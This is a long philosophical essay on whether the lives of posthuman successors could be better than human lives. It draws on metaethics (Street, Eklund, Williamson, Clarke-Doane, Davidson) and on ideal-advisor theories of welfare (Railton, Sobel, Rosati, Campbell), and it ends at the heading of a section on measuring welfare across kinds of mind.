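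Whether value clusters around human lives depends partly on what value is. If things are good because creatures like us care about them, we should expect clustering, since human ways of life developed around human concerns. If value is independent of anyone's attitudes, clustering would be a remarkable coincidence. Natural selection shaped human minds to leave descendants, and there is no reason why the ways of life that did so should also be the best available. Bostrom's challenge to explain why the human range should contain all the best lives is therefore much harder to answer if value is independent of attitudes.

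However, he does not want his case to depend on it. He points out that on the philosopher David Lewis's theory, something is a value for you if you would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. Posthuman goods could then already be among our values, although we cannot yet appreciate them. This shows that tying value to human attitudes leaves room for great unfamiliar goods, but not that any exist or that they outweigh the goods we know.

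### Unimagined evils

Bostrom's six steps apply equally well to evils. A chimpanzee presumably cannot understand the dread of a medical diagnosis months away, or the ruin that a false accusation can bring. If humans have such limits too, there may be torments that no human can imagine. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the worst experiences, like the best, are far more extreme than most others. They also find it intuitively plausible that the worst feasible world is much further below zero than the best one is above it. So even if most possible value lies beyond human experience, most possible disvalue may lie there too, and there may be more disvalue than value.

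Bostrom can grant all this, because he recommends aiming at the good possibilities. Exploration breaks the symmetry between good and bad outcomes when explorers can turn back. Suppose a change to someone's mind is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100 over a lifetime. If the change is permanent, its expected value is zero. If she can undo a bad result after suffering a hundredth of the harm, the expected value is 49.5, the average of 100 and −1. Larger possible gains and losses would make the experiment still more attractive. This is a good argument for the "careful, incremental exploration" that Bostrom favours. In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) also sees some reason to proceed incrementally, even for people who welcome radical enhancement.

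But Blackford also observes that radical enhancement would change the values by which people later judge the decision to enhance. People who had made a terrible mistake might therefore not recognize it. Turning back also helps little when the change is the creation of new beings. Ending a society of miserable minds would not undo what they had already suffered, and might itself wrong them.

### What would be lost

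Humans are the judges in Bostrom's comparison with chimpanzees, and they find human life richer because it contains philosophy and complicated friendships, which humans value. A chimpanzee that could compare the two lives might miss the climbing. In *Book review*, which discusses Agar's *Humanity's End* (2010), Bronstein (2010) turns the comparison against Bostrom by remarking that few humans take great joy in picking lice from each other's hair or fishing for ants with sticks. Posthumans may likewise not share the pleasures of humans.

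The child who grows up to fall in love is a better example for Bostrom, since the same person has experienced both childhood play and adult love. But the adult makes the judgment, and she may no longer be able to remember what an afternoon of make-believe was like. Bostrom could also drop the claim that human goods are greater. Even if chimpanzees' lives are just as good as ours, their inability to grasp music or mathematics shows that one kind of mind can be unable to grasp another's goods. But the comparison with chimpanzees would then no longer support the idea that the goods we cannot grasp are *better* than ours.

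Agar argues that which experiences are valuable depends on one's species, and that humans therefore have a strong reason to remain human. He accepts enhancements that keep people within or close to the present human range and rejects those that take them far beyond it, such as one that would give them an intellect far greater than Einstein's. According to Bronstein, Agar's main objection is that there is no evidence that posthumans would share any of our values, relationships or cultural products. The things Agar admires in human life include courage in adversity and long relationships between people whose identities stay fairly stable. Beings who had removed adversity from their surroundings and never stopped expanding their minds might have little use for either.

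Agar also borrows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's distinction between the external and internal goods of a practice. Prize money is an external good of chess, which a player might gain in some other way. The experience of planning an attack is an internal good, which a player can get only by playing. A mind that saw the best move instantly would win more prizes, but it might lose the experiences that made the game worth playing.

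Bostrom replies that a listener who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs, and that posthumans who found old challenges too easy could take up harder ones. Bronstein thinks Agar is right to ask what such predictions about posthuman tastes are based on. The point about harder challenges is more persuasive, but these challenges would replace human goods, and someone who loves chess may not feel compensated by a better game she will never understand.

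Bostrom also considers the idea that becoming posthuman would be no more of an improvement for a human than becoming a rhododendron would be for a clover, since a thriving clover thrives just as much as a thriving rhododendron. He answers that plants have interests only in a metaphorical sense, based on their functions, while a person's interests depend partly on what she cares about or would care about under certain conditions, and so may reach beyond her species. Blackford reports a similar challenge from Niko Kolodny, who asks why people should not "chafe at being confined to the merely human".

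Agar can accept that posthumans could live splendidly by their own standards. But if the value of experiences is relative to species, there may be no neutral total against which to measure the share made up of human goods, and the claim that most possible value lies beyond human experience would then have no clear meaning. Buchanan suggests that people have a standard "somewhat independent" of human nature, because they can judge human nature to be a mixture of good and bad. Blackford finds this reasonable but notes that Buchanan does not say where the standard comes from or whether it has any objective authority.

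## By whose standard would such a future be good?

Whether a standard of the kind Buchanan wants could exist depends on what value is, which is a question for metaethics. Realists hold that at least some truths about what is good do not depend on anyone's evaluative attitudes, such as desires, approval and value judgements. If they are right, a single standard covers humans and their successors, and either side could be mistaken about it. Antirealists hold that what is good depends on what valuers care about, or would care about after reflection. An antirealist who compares the human future with the successor future therefore has to say whose caring counts.

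### A standard humans may be unable to detect

If there is a single standard, humans still have to find out what it implies about the successors' projects. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that evolution makes it very hard for a realist to explain how humans could do this.

She starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value. Ancestors who felt drawn to protect their children left more descendants than those who did not. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might often feel they had reason to kill another male's offspring, and females might not hold it against them. If humans had evolved like social insects, they might see their own survival as good only so far as it served the community. Humans' considered moral views would presumably have differed accordingly.

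A realist about value must explain how evolution's influence on our values relates to the independent truths about value. If there is no relation, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Some of our value judgements might be right by luck, but most would probably be wrong. Street argues that reflection cannot correct these errors, because people can test a value judgement only against their other value judgements, which evolution also shaped.

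The realist can say instead that evolution favoured true judgements about value, because ancestors who could recognise what was really good survived better. Street thinks a better explanation is that parents who judged that they should care for their children did so, and therefore left more children, whether or not the judgement was true. This explanation is simpler because it does not involve evaluative truths. It also accounts for tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group.

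The dilemma is about human values in general, but it is worse for goods that our ancestors never encountered. Street points out that most organisms would gain nothing from detecting electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies, and would waste energy on the equipment. Similarly, if the shared stream of thought in a merging mind has great final value, sensitivity to that value could not have helped our ancestors survive, because none of them could enter that state. Even if evolution did track the truth about friendship and parental care, that is no reason to expect humans to recognise this value. Natural selection's indifference to value, which seemed to support the idea that the best lives might lie outside the human range, also suggests that we might not recognise those lives as good if we saw them.

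In one of several realist replies, *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015), Artiga argues that the three main objections to the tracking account fail. If he is right, realists can explain how humans came to know about the goods that our ancestors benefited from noticing, but this explanation does not extend to the merging mind.

A more promising reply for unfamiliar goods is that moral knowledge is a by-product of other abilities. Humans can do astrophysics, although no ancestor needed it, and perhaps general intelligence can discover truths about value in the same way. Street answers that grasping such truths would take a specialised ability, which is no more likely than the human eye to arise by accident. If it developed from a simpler grasp of value, the realist must explain where that came from. The comparison with astrophysics is also imperfect, because astronomers can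 check their theories against new observations and nobody has an instrument that detects value. But a realist may not need a separate ability to recognise each good. If she knows that understanding is good, she can apply this to forms of understanding that no ancestor had. This would cover many of Bostrom's posthuman goods, though not goods that fall outside all human concepts.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that, whether a certain normative claim is true or false, the realist can accept one side of the dilemma. For example, the claim might be that pain is usually bad. If it is true, creatures that evolved to avoid pain are right about at least that much. If it is false, human values are badly wrong, and a realist who accepts this has made no mistake. This may protect realism, but the argument starts from a claim that people can state, and nobody can state the corresponding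 claim about a good they cannot conceive.

*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a philosophy course, describes another common response. If Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief, and it seems absurd that what we have reason to believe should depend on our attitudes. Street says in a note that she thinks the dilemma extends to reasons for belief, so the response will persuade only people who find that consequence harder to accept than she does.

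### Our attitudes or theirs?

If value depends on attitudes, there is no independent standard that humans could fail to recognise. Street gives the example of a constructivist view, on which a person has a reason to do something if she would judge so in reflective equilibrium, the state in which her value judgements fit together after she has tested them against one another and the facts. She can therefore be wrong about her own reasons, as a bigot is if his prejudice would not survive the test. But she starts from her own attitudes, and beings who start with different attitudes may end up with different reasons. On ideal-advisor theories, the standard is what a fully informed version of a person would want for her, so it also depends on her attitudes.

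It is very easy for a future to count as good if we judge our successors by their own attitudes, although doing so seems respectful. Suppose we could create either beings who want to understand the universe or beings who want only to count to a million over and over, and that either kind would get what it wanted and approve of its life on reflection. Each future would then be good by its inhabitants' standard. We could not choose between the two futures by consulting the inhabitants, because our choice determines which inhabitants there will be.

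Human attitudes do give an answer here, since most people would prefer the beings who want to understand the universe. These attitudes need not be narrow. Many parents want their children to live by values of their own, and people might want the same for their successors. People could then accept the successors' standard on many questions, but probably not if the successors approved of tormenting a minority among them. But the successors could also condemn our standard by their own, and on this view neither side need be mistaken.

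Street's "ideally coherent eccentrics" are imaginary beings meant to show that reflection would not lead all consistent valuers to a shared standard. They know all the ordinary facts and their values are consistent, but they value things that seem mad or monstrous to us. One is a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants to torture people for fun. On a constructivist view, he seems to have a reason to do so, because the desire is consistent with the rest of his values.

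The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a milder pain on Wednesday. Parfit used him as an example of plain irrationality. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes Street's defense of a version of this man, called Indy. Perhaps because of some odd evolutionary history, Indy regularly becomes detached from pain, rather like a monk walking on hot coals, and these periods happen to fall on Tuesdays. He does not mind the pain beforehand, at the time or afterwards, and once we know this he no longer seems so irrational.

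*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that Indy's pain feels different on Tuesdays, so he may be responding to how it feels rather than to the day. To test this, it imagines him choosing between two sessions in a machine that controls his experience. On Tuesday the machine would cause intense suffering and prevent his usual detachment, if necessary by convincing him that it was Wednesday. On the real Wednesday it would cause only moderate suffering. If Indy picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he picks Tuesday, he seems as irrational as the man in Parfit's original example.

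This shows that Indy made sense to us because he had a reason we could share. It does not rule out a consistent being who would choose the Tuesday session. The choice seems irrational to humans, and a realist can treat that as evidence of a standard that applies to everyone. But evolution would have given humans a strong concern for their own futures whether or not such a standard existed, so the choice would seem irrational to us either way. Even if the successors reason flawlessly, then, we cannot assume that their values would resemble ours.

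### Two words for "good"

Suppose that humans use "good" to praise, set goals and decide what to do, and their successors use a word of their own in the same way, but the two words refer to different properties. Matti Eklund discusses such alternative normative concepts in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). The successors might correctly apply their word to a future that humans correctly call bad. Neither group would be wrong about the facts, but they would try to bring about different futures.

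Asking which concept is the right one already uses an evaluative word, "right". If humans ask which concept they ought to use, the human "ought" presumably favours the human concept, while the successors' counterpart of "ought" presumably favours theirs. A neutral judge would need a third word, which could also have rivals if it could guide choices. This makes it hard even to state what the two groups disagree about. Eklund considers the idea that a concept's role might determine what it refers to, so that no two concepts with the same role could refer to different things. That would rule the case out, but a realist would have to explain why the role determines reference so firmly when the beings using the concepts care about such different things.

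Street describes two communities whose words for "good" pick out different properties because their attitudes differ. She says the communities would be talking past each other, and that no independent standard would make one word better than the other. She concludes that a view is not genuinely realist if it holds that attitudes fix the meaning of "good" in this way.

Timothy Williamson disagrees. In *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021), he argues that we should treat language about value like any other language unless someone shows that it works differently. If people had used the numeral "2" to mean three, the formula E = mc² would have been false, but that does not make physics depend on human minds. Similarly, human attitudes may determine which property the word "good" picks out, but it does not follow that they determine which things have that property. In *Good as Usual* (2025), Williamson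 therefore asks why the two communities could not both be stating mind-independent truths. He adds that one community's distinction might be more "natural", meaning that it matches a real division in the world more closely, as the category "gold" does compared with "shiny yellow things".

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, accepts most of this but argues that it does not settle what anyone should do. Someone could master both vocabularies and know all the facts about value that either can express. She would know that she *ought* to protect the human future and that she *ought-twin* to replace it with the successor future, where "ought-twin" is the successors' word. She would have no false beliefs, but she would still have to decide which future to bring about. Telling her that she ought to follow "ought" would not help, because it is equally true that she ought-twin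 to follow "ought-twin".

Clarke-Doane considers the reply that "ought" might pick out the more natural property. He borrows an example from Eklund in which two communities have different words for "tasty". One word happens to match a more fundamental property because the people who use it like food that contains a certain chemical element, but nobody would conclude that they have better taste. Another reply is that knowing what you ought to do is the same thing as settling what to do, so nothing remains to decide. Clarke-Doane answers that if "settling" is a factual relation, there is also a "settling-twin", and the problem returns. If it means making a commitment, then the question is closed by the commitment rather than the knowledge.

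The reply about settling is convincing for a person with one vocabulary. If she sincerely concludes that she ought, all things considered, to keep a promise, it is odd for her to go on wondering whether to keep it. But a person who has mastered both vocabularies has reached two such conclusions, and they conflict. Clarke-Doane's argument also applies to antirealists who think value judgements state facts about attitudes. The only view it does not apply to is non-cognitivism, which holds that deciding what one ought to do is more like forming an intention than learning a fact. If he is right, people could know exactly how good the successor future is by each standard and still have to choose which standard to act on.

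### Could their values be wholly alien?

So far we have assumed that humans could tell which of the successors' words did the job of "good". The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave an argument that implies they could, at least for any beings who have values at all. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argues that a wholly untranslatable scheme of thought makes no sense. The argument runs roughly as follows:

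1. A conceptual scheme goes with a language, so a wholly different scheme would belong to a language that we could not translate at all.
2. To count as a scheme, it would have to fit the evidence, and a set of sentences that fits all possible evidence is simply true. So the alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable.
3. We understand truth in another language by means of translation. We explain that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.
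4. So we have no idea what it would mean for sentences to be true but impossible to translate.

Davidson also argues that we can interpret people only by assuming that they mostly believe what we take to be true. If a stranger says a word whenever it rains, we guess that it means "rain" because we assume he has noticed the weather. We could not begin to interpret him if we assumed he might be wrong about everything. We can therefore identify disagreements with someone only if we agree with them about most things.

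The same seems to hold for values. If the successors used a word for things that we could see no point in seeking, we would have no reason to translate it as "good" rather than "heavy" or "old". Any being that we could recognise as having values would then share many of ours. We understand even Caligula and Indy partly because so much else about them is ordinary. Humans and successors might still disagree, but they would have some common ground to argue from.

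Nagel replies to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining a world in which everyone permanently has the mind of a nine-year-old. If one of them argued that nothing could be true unless they could understand it, he would be wrong, because general relativity would still be true even though none of them could understand it. We may be in the same position relative to the successors. The example shows that some truths can be beyond a particular group's understanding, so Davidson needs a further argument to show that none are beyond ours.

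Davidson anticipated a different objection, that humans might be able to translate Saturnian, and Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian, even though humans could not. He answered that if Saturnians seemed to tell us about their translations, we would have to wonder whether we had understood Saturnian correctly. This answer is less convincing when applied to our descendants. Every generation might talk easily with its parents and its children, so that nobody ever had reason to doubt a translation, while people a thousand generations apart could not understand each other at all.

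The argument is also weaker against partial failures of translation than against total failure. Humans might understand what the successors say about stars, hunger and promises but not the word they use for what matters most to them. The philosopher David Roden takes seriously the possibility of posthumans whom we could not interpret at all, but even a partial failure could hide the values on which an assessment depends.

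### Is suffering bad for every mind?

If all minds share some values, the best candidate is that suffering is bad for whoever experiences it. Realists often use pain as their clearest example. Street focuses on the claim that a person's pain gives *that person* a reason to stop it, and asks what realists mean by "pain".

By "pain", realists might mean a sensation that someone could have without minding it. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they feel the same sensation as before but it no longer bothers them. Street imagines a drug that makes a patient enjoy the sensation from his broken leg. The patient still has good reasons to let the leg heal, but it is hard to believe that he is wrong to welcome the feeling itself. Realists might instead say that a sensation is a pain only if the creature feeling it unreflectively takes it to be something to avoid or stop. Pain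 may then be bad for every creature that feels it, but its badness depends partly on the creature's attitude, which is what Street takes realists to deny.

Realists can accept that the badness of pain depends on the sufferer recoiling from it. They deny that it depends on what anyone *believes* or *judges* about the pain, and recoiling from a burn is neither a belief nor a judgement. This answer seems fair, and it narrows the dispute, because both sides can accept that if an unfamiliar mind recoils from one of its own states, the state is bad for that mind unless something else about the mind makes it not bad.

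Suppose the successors recoil from a certain state but treat it as sacred, and still do both after examining all their values together. A constructivist may have to say that they have reason to seek the state out, since on this view reflection could change what they have reason to do. A realist can say that the state is bad for them even if it serves some greater good. The principle that a state is bad for a mind that recoils from it is therefore most secure when the mind's immediate reaction and considered judgement agree.

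Even then, the principle may not give *others* a reason to act. The coherent Caligula can agree that torture is bad for his victims and still want to torture them. Someone who cares about the victims can use the principle to rank a future with less agony above an otherwise identical one with more. But it does not apply to the planner, which feels nothing, or to the neutral mind, which never suffers. It also cannot settle whether a thriving successor future would be better than a world with no minds, because neither has to contain suffering.

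### Mapping values without endorsing them

People can study how values might change without first deciding which values are correct. In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher proposes a systematic method for doing so. He wants to map the axiologies (theories of what is good and bad) that human and posthuman civilisations might adopt, and work out how a civilisation could move from one to another. He distinguishes how values *will* change, or are likely to, from how they *should*. He thinks many studies of the future go wrong by assuming that technology will change enormously while values stay much the same.

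On Danaher's account, an axiology specifies what is good and bad, which beings are moral patients, how these goods and beings rank, and how to respond to value, for example by maximising or protecting it. A society can change its axiology by adding or removing goods, including or excluding beings, or changing its priorities. The abolition of slavery gave full standing to people whom many societies had ranked as inferior. As religion lost influence in industrial societies, many people stopped regarding sex before marriage as bad.

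Values can change because of new ideas or new material conditions. Danaher draws on the historian Ian Morris, who argues that values depend on how a society gets its energy. Foragers had an uncertain food supply and tended to share, while farming societies relied on heavy manual labour and came to justify hierarchy and slavery. Danaher's own model for the coming decades is based instead on whether a society favours problem-solving by individuals, groups or machines. He places societies in a triangle with one of these at each corner, and suggests that a society moving towards a corner will adopt values that support that kind of intelligence.

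One objection is that nobody can step outside their own moral outlook to imagine another. Danaher replies that a historian can work out what it was like to believe in phlogiston, a substance that early chemists thought burning things released, without believing in it herself. Students of future values can likewise visit other moral outlooks as "tourists". However, the historian is studying fellow humans and can read what they wrote, whereas the successors have left no writings. To keep his map of possible value systems manageable, Danaher relies on goods that philosophers already discuss, such as pleasure, knowledge, friendship and beauty. He admits that the full range of value systems is probably larger than anyone can imagine. His method can therefore show how a future society might combine or rank familiar goods in unfamiliar ways, but it cannot add a good for which humans have no concept.

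## Could a fully informed judge compare such a life with a human one?

Danaher's tourist only imagines other moral outlooks. A judge who had lived both as a human and as one of the successors would seem much better able to compare their lives. Several philosophers use roughly this kind of judge as the standard for how well any life goes.

### Mill's competent judges

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one that people who know both prefer. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, puts the idea more generally. If someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option does more for her welfare. This test works well enough for ice cream flavours, because someone can taste both and remain the same person.

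Mill also compared species in this way. He thought it better to be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig, and said that a pig who disagreed would know only its own side of the question. But strictly speaking, humans also know only their own side, since they have never eaten or dozed in the sun as pigs. Mill has to assume that a pig's pleasures are much like human bodily pleasures. That may be roughly true, but nobody has grounds for assuming the same about the successors.

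Mill's test requires a judge who has known both lives, which rules out a human who has never been a successor and a successor who has never been human. A woman who began as a human and gradually became a successor comes closest to passing, but she would compare the two lives using her successor mind, and her memories may no longer preserve what being human was like. If she preferred being a successor, and a successor who had become human preferred being human, the test would give us no way to decide which of them to believe.

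### From real judges to ideal advisors

Philosophers who liked Mill's approach replaced the experienced judge with an imaginary one. A post on the forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, explains the reasoning. If whatever a man wants were good for him, then a man who mistook a glass of bleach for water would benefit from drinking it. It seems better to ask what he would want if he were fully informed. But a woman who is going to the cinema benefits from looking up when the film starts, and a fully informed version of her would not want to look it up, because she would already know. So these philosophers ask what the informed version would want *for* the actual woman. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls this figure an "Ideal Advisor".

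On Peter Railton's influential 1986 account, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and made no errors of reasoning. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, calls the actual person A and the fully informed advisor A+. A+ has perfect memory and reasoning, and knows A's history and psychology and every possibility open to A. Suppose A+ would like to spend her own time proving theorems but would want A to take up gardening. On Railton's account, gardening is what is good for A.

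*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1989) defines a value as whatever we would want to want if we knew it perfectly and thought about it clearly, a definition Bostrom borrowed. Sobel notes that Lewis's judge needs completely accurate powers of imagination, but not knowledge of every truth. Unfamiliar minds are no easier to judge by this standard than by Railton's seemingly more demanding standard of full information, because a human cannot accurately imagine a bat's experience.

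Bostrom relies on the word "would" in this definition when he says that posthuman goods may already be among our values. A lump of sugar is soluble even if it never touches water, because it would dissolve if it did. Similarly, something can be a value for us even if we lack the "receptive faculties" needed to know it. Bostrom concludes that people can seek posthuman values without giving up their own, since some human ideals may be achievable only by minds unlike ours.

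This argument is vulnerable because sugar already has the structure that makes it dissolve, whereas a human has to acquire new faculties before she can be acquainted with the posthuman good, and her preference may come from those faculties. The philosopher David Velleman raised a similar problem for an earlier theory. According to Campbell, Velleman argued that nobody could know everything without large psychological changes, and that many different changes would suffice but might lead to different desires. Suppose surgeons could rewire a woman's brain in either of two ways to let her hear posthuman music. After one operation she loves the music, and after the other she hears it just as accurately but is indifferent. Lewis's definition needs a further rule to determine which result reveals what she values now.

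### Sobel's objection

Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that such accounts are unworkable. The fully informed advisor has to evaluate every life the person could lead. Sobel claims that some lives cannot be evaluated from a description, so the advisor must experience them, and that living one life can leave someone unable to experience another without bias. In his example, an advisor who had already tried several of a person's possible first kisses could not experience the next one as someone who had never kissed anyone would.

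This rules out living the lives in sequence and remembering them all. Campbell gives the example of John F. Kennedy's assassination. If it occurs in many of the lives the advisor samples, the news will shock her only the first time, though it would shock the person living each life.

Sobel therefore considers an advisor who forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. She experiences each life as its owner would, but she must compare them after the memories return, when all the lives have shaped her outlook. Suppose one life was devout and another happily atheist. Remembering years of prayer while also remembering a lifetime of finding prayer absurd may be nothing like praying. She could report how the devout life strikes her now, but this may differ greatly from how good it was to live. She also cannot adopt both outlooks at once, because the devout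 life involves a confidence that the atheist one excludes.

Sobel adds that recovering the memories of so many lives might drive the advisor insane. Requiring her to be sane will not help if anyone enough like the original person to speak for her would also break down. The advisor might also be so used to her own perfection that she judged the ordinary person better off dead, much as someone might undervalue life with a brain injury by comparing it with life before the accident. Since people change, each person also has many possible advisors. Campbell asks whether the right advisor for a woman of fifty is an idealised version of her at five, at twenty or at her present age. If these advisors disagree, defenders of the theory have to explain whose advice counts.

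Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, quotes Sobel's more general claim that the limitations removed from the advisor "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For instance, someone who can have only one career may care about it partly because it rules out the others.

### Whose advisor is it?

Rosati asks why anyone should care what such a being wants for her. She holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how this hurts them. If the woman has none, the advisor's wishes may not matter to her, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie merely because an imaginary self who loves chocolate wants her to.

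Rosati also doubts that the idea of the advisor is coherent. It takes a different kind of person to appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others than to appreciate one of resolute obtuseness. An advisor who could fully appreciate both would be so changeable that she had no personality of her own from which to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

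Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, accepts that information often improves what people want. His own wish to see a man hanged would vanish if he learned that the man was the defence attorney, not the accused. But he argues that a fully informed version of a person would differ so much from the original that its wishes for him might have no bearing on his good. He adds that learning enough to judge would take lifetimes, and that repeating an experience can make the judge bored, bitter or indifferent. A defender can give the judge unlimited time and immunity to boredom, but each change makes the judge less like the person she advises, which strengthens Loeb's main objection.

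### What the replies can save

One reply is that a judge can assess a life without living it. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of the debate, reports that Anton Tupa argued this in his 2006 doctoral thesis because he doubted that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. Knowing what a headache feels like may add little to knowing that it hurts, keeps a person from sleeping and makes her want it to stop. But a judge might have no concepts for the important facts about an unfamiliar mind, and then she could not learn them from a description.

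Gwern replies that Sobel demands an infallible judge, and that the same demand would discredit every other theory too, since any agent applying any moral system can make mistakes. This is a fair answer where the errors are small, but it is less reassuring where a judge has no idea how far or in which direction her memory is wrong.

Campbell describes a judge who can enter any of a person's possible lives as often as she likes, forgetting herself each time. She then compares the lives in pairs, only by how satisfying they felt. A life scores two points for a win and one for a tie. If she cannot tell which of X and Y was more satisfying, or which of Y and Z, but is sure that X was more satisfying than Z, then X scores three points, Y two and Z one. Campbell expects different judges to agree, because how satisfying a life felt is a fact about that life, which the judge merely detects. He concedes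 that nobody can fully appreciate a sadist's delight and a philanthropist's at the same moment, but people also compare chocolate and strawberry without tasting both at once.

That answer works for Campbell's purpose because he uses the judge only to measure satisfaction. He does not claim that she would recommend the most satisfying life, since it might be a serial killer's. He admits that if there were no prior fact about satisfaction for her to measure, the disagreement between judges would return, and that he knows of no adequate solution to it.

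The post by crazy88 discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI should act on what humans would want if they knew more and thought faster. To work out what one person would want without relying on a single judge, the AI could simulate many versions of her, each developing along a different path, and let them vote and trade as members of a parliament. No member has to undergo amnesia, and the vote combines their opinions. But no member has experienced all the lives either, so each may misjudge the others'. crazy88 accepts that this might defeat a definition of what is good for her, though perhaps not a rough method of finding out. The result also depends on which versions are included, so if most of her possible lives would drive her insane, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would be insane.

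Other replies address the advisor's authority. In *The Normative Authority of Our Fully Informed Judgements*, Beaulieu (1997) argues that a person's ideals about whom to become are already among her motives, so an advisor who starts from her motives can take them into account. This would help with a wish to be more empathetic, but not with an ideal the person has never been able to form. Sarch (2010) rejects the premise that a person must be capable of caring about whatever is good for her. If he is right, this undermines both Rosati's complaint and one of the main reasons for consulting a version of the person herself.

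Norlin suggests that the judge need only know everything that a person is *capable* of knowing. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends a similarly modest theory, based on preferences that people can form from accurate information and careful judgement, and calls the fully idealised version untenable. The modest theory may be the best one for ordinary choices about careers and medical treatment. But it avoids Sobel's objections because it no longer requires anyone to judge lives they cannot comprehend, so it cannot be used to compare a human life with an unfamiliar one.

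### A mind with a sense we lack

Some animals can detect magnetic fields, and Bostrom sees no fundamental reason why humans could not acquire new senses. Suppose Ana gains a magnetic sense for a year and then loses it. As Sobel would predict, the year will have affected her view of life without the sense, and she may not remember exactly what sensing north felt like. But she can still compare the two conditions about as well as someone who has lived in two cities can compare those. Because her concerns have hardly changed, her earlier self has good reason to listen to her. Bostrom's use of Lewis is most convincing in a case like this.

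The navigator has never seen or heard anything, and its art and friendships take place through magnetic fields. To know this life from the inside, Ana's advisor must temporarily lose sight, hearing and all memory of them. Even if she manages this, she has no faculty for recalling a magnetic symphony when she wakes as a human, so her memory of the navigator's life has faded before she can compare the two. If she keeps the magnetic sense on waking, she can recall both lives, but as a being with more senses than either Ana or the navigator, so both may strike her as deprived. When a mind differs this much from a human one, she can still experience each life, but she can no longer compare them reliably.

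Suppose, finally, that the navigator's life centers on a concern with no human counterpart, and that nobody can fully appreciate the life without sharing it. An advisor who keeps the concern after waking will probably find human life empty. If she returns to Ana's concerns, she will remember centuries of devotion to something that now seems pointless. With neither set of concerns, she has no basis for choosing, like Rosati's chameleon. The advisor's authority therefore fails here too, because Ana has no clear reason to accept the verdict of an advisor who kept the navigator's concern, nor the navigator that of one who gave it up.

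A further difficulty, which does not depend on memory or imagination, is that an ideal advisor ranks the lives open to *one* individual. Bostrom thinks that Ana could gain many capacities and remain herself, especially if she kept her most important memories, activities and feelings. But he accepts that some ways of being may be impossible for us because any being that lived in those ways would be too different to be one of us. If the navigator's life is like that, Ana's advisor cannot recommend it to her or warn her against it. The navigator would have its own advisor, and each advisor might be delighted with how its charge was living, but that would not show which of the two was better off. One could instead ask whether someone would rather be Ana in her situation or the navigator in its situation, but such "extended" preferences raise the problem of a common scale.

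### No fact, or no way to find out?

The philosopher David Enoch has asked why theories that base welfare on desires should idealise those desires. A new battery can make a watch more accurate only because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. Enoch thinks idealising likewise makes sense only if the judge is detecting something independent of her.

Despite his earlier objections, Sobel considers informed-desire theories the most plausible account of welfare, and he answers that she is. The judge detects what each option would be like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple and does not want any may still benefit from eating it, if he would love the taste. A desire based on a false picture of something is not, in a sense, a desire for that thing as it really is. Once the picture is accurate, however, the desire itself makes the option good for the person. Sobel adds that this reasoning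 justifies an idealisation only to the extent that it gives the judge an accurate forecast. By that standard, the justification is weak for Ana and the navigator.

Sobel's answer separates what each life is like from which life is better. If Nagel is right, there are facts about what it is like to be Ana and what it is like to be the navigator, whether or not any one mind can grasp both. The judge's failure shows only that those facts are hard to discover. Whether there is also a fact about which life is better depends on what makes lives good. For a hedonist who thinks that both minds' pleasures have definite, comparable amounts, the judge would only detect which life is better, so the judge's failure does not change the answer. A realist with a list of goods can say the same. But if a life is better only because a suitably informed judge would prefer it, and no such judge is possible, then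 neither life is better than the other. If equally qualified judges disagree, a commenter on Gwern's post suggests that we should regard the lives as incomparable, just as a good definition of baldness need not classify every head as bald or not bald.

The objections by themselves therefore show only that we cannot find out which life is better by asking such a judge. To conclude that there is no fact about which life is better, we must also assume, as the ideal-advisor theory does, that the judge's preference is what makes a life better. The success of the objections is also a reason to doubt that assumption. Anyone confident that either Ana or the navigator is better off can reject the theory and still hold that there is a fact about who is better off.

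Even on that theory, the judge may still be able to compare some pairs of lives. Another commenter on the post imagines Alice, who spends a day reading a good book, and Bob, who spends it being beaten up by angry baboons. He can tell that Alice's day is better, so he wonders how Sobel could have shown that nobody can judge lives. A reply compares this with computer programs. Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop, yet anyone can see that a program consisting only of the instruction "halt" will stop. Sobel's argument likewise concerns a judge who could rank *all* of a person's possible lives. If the navigator recoils from agony as humans do, the argument gives no reason to doubt that thriving is better for the navigator than agony.

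## Can welfare be measured on one scale across kinds of mind?

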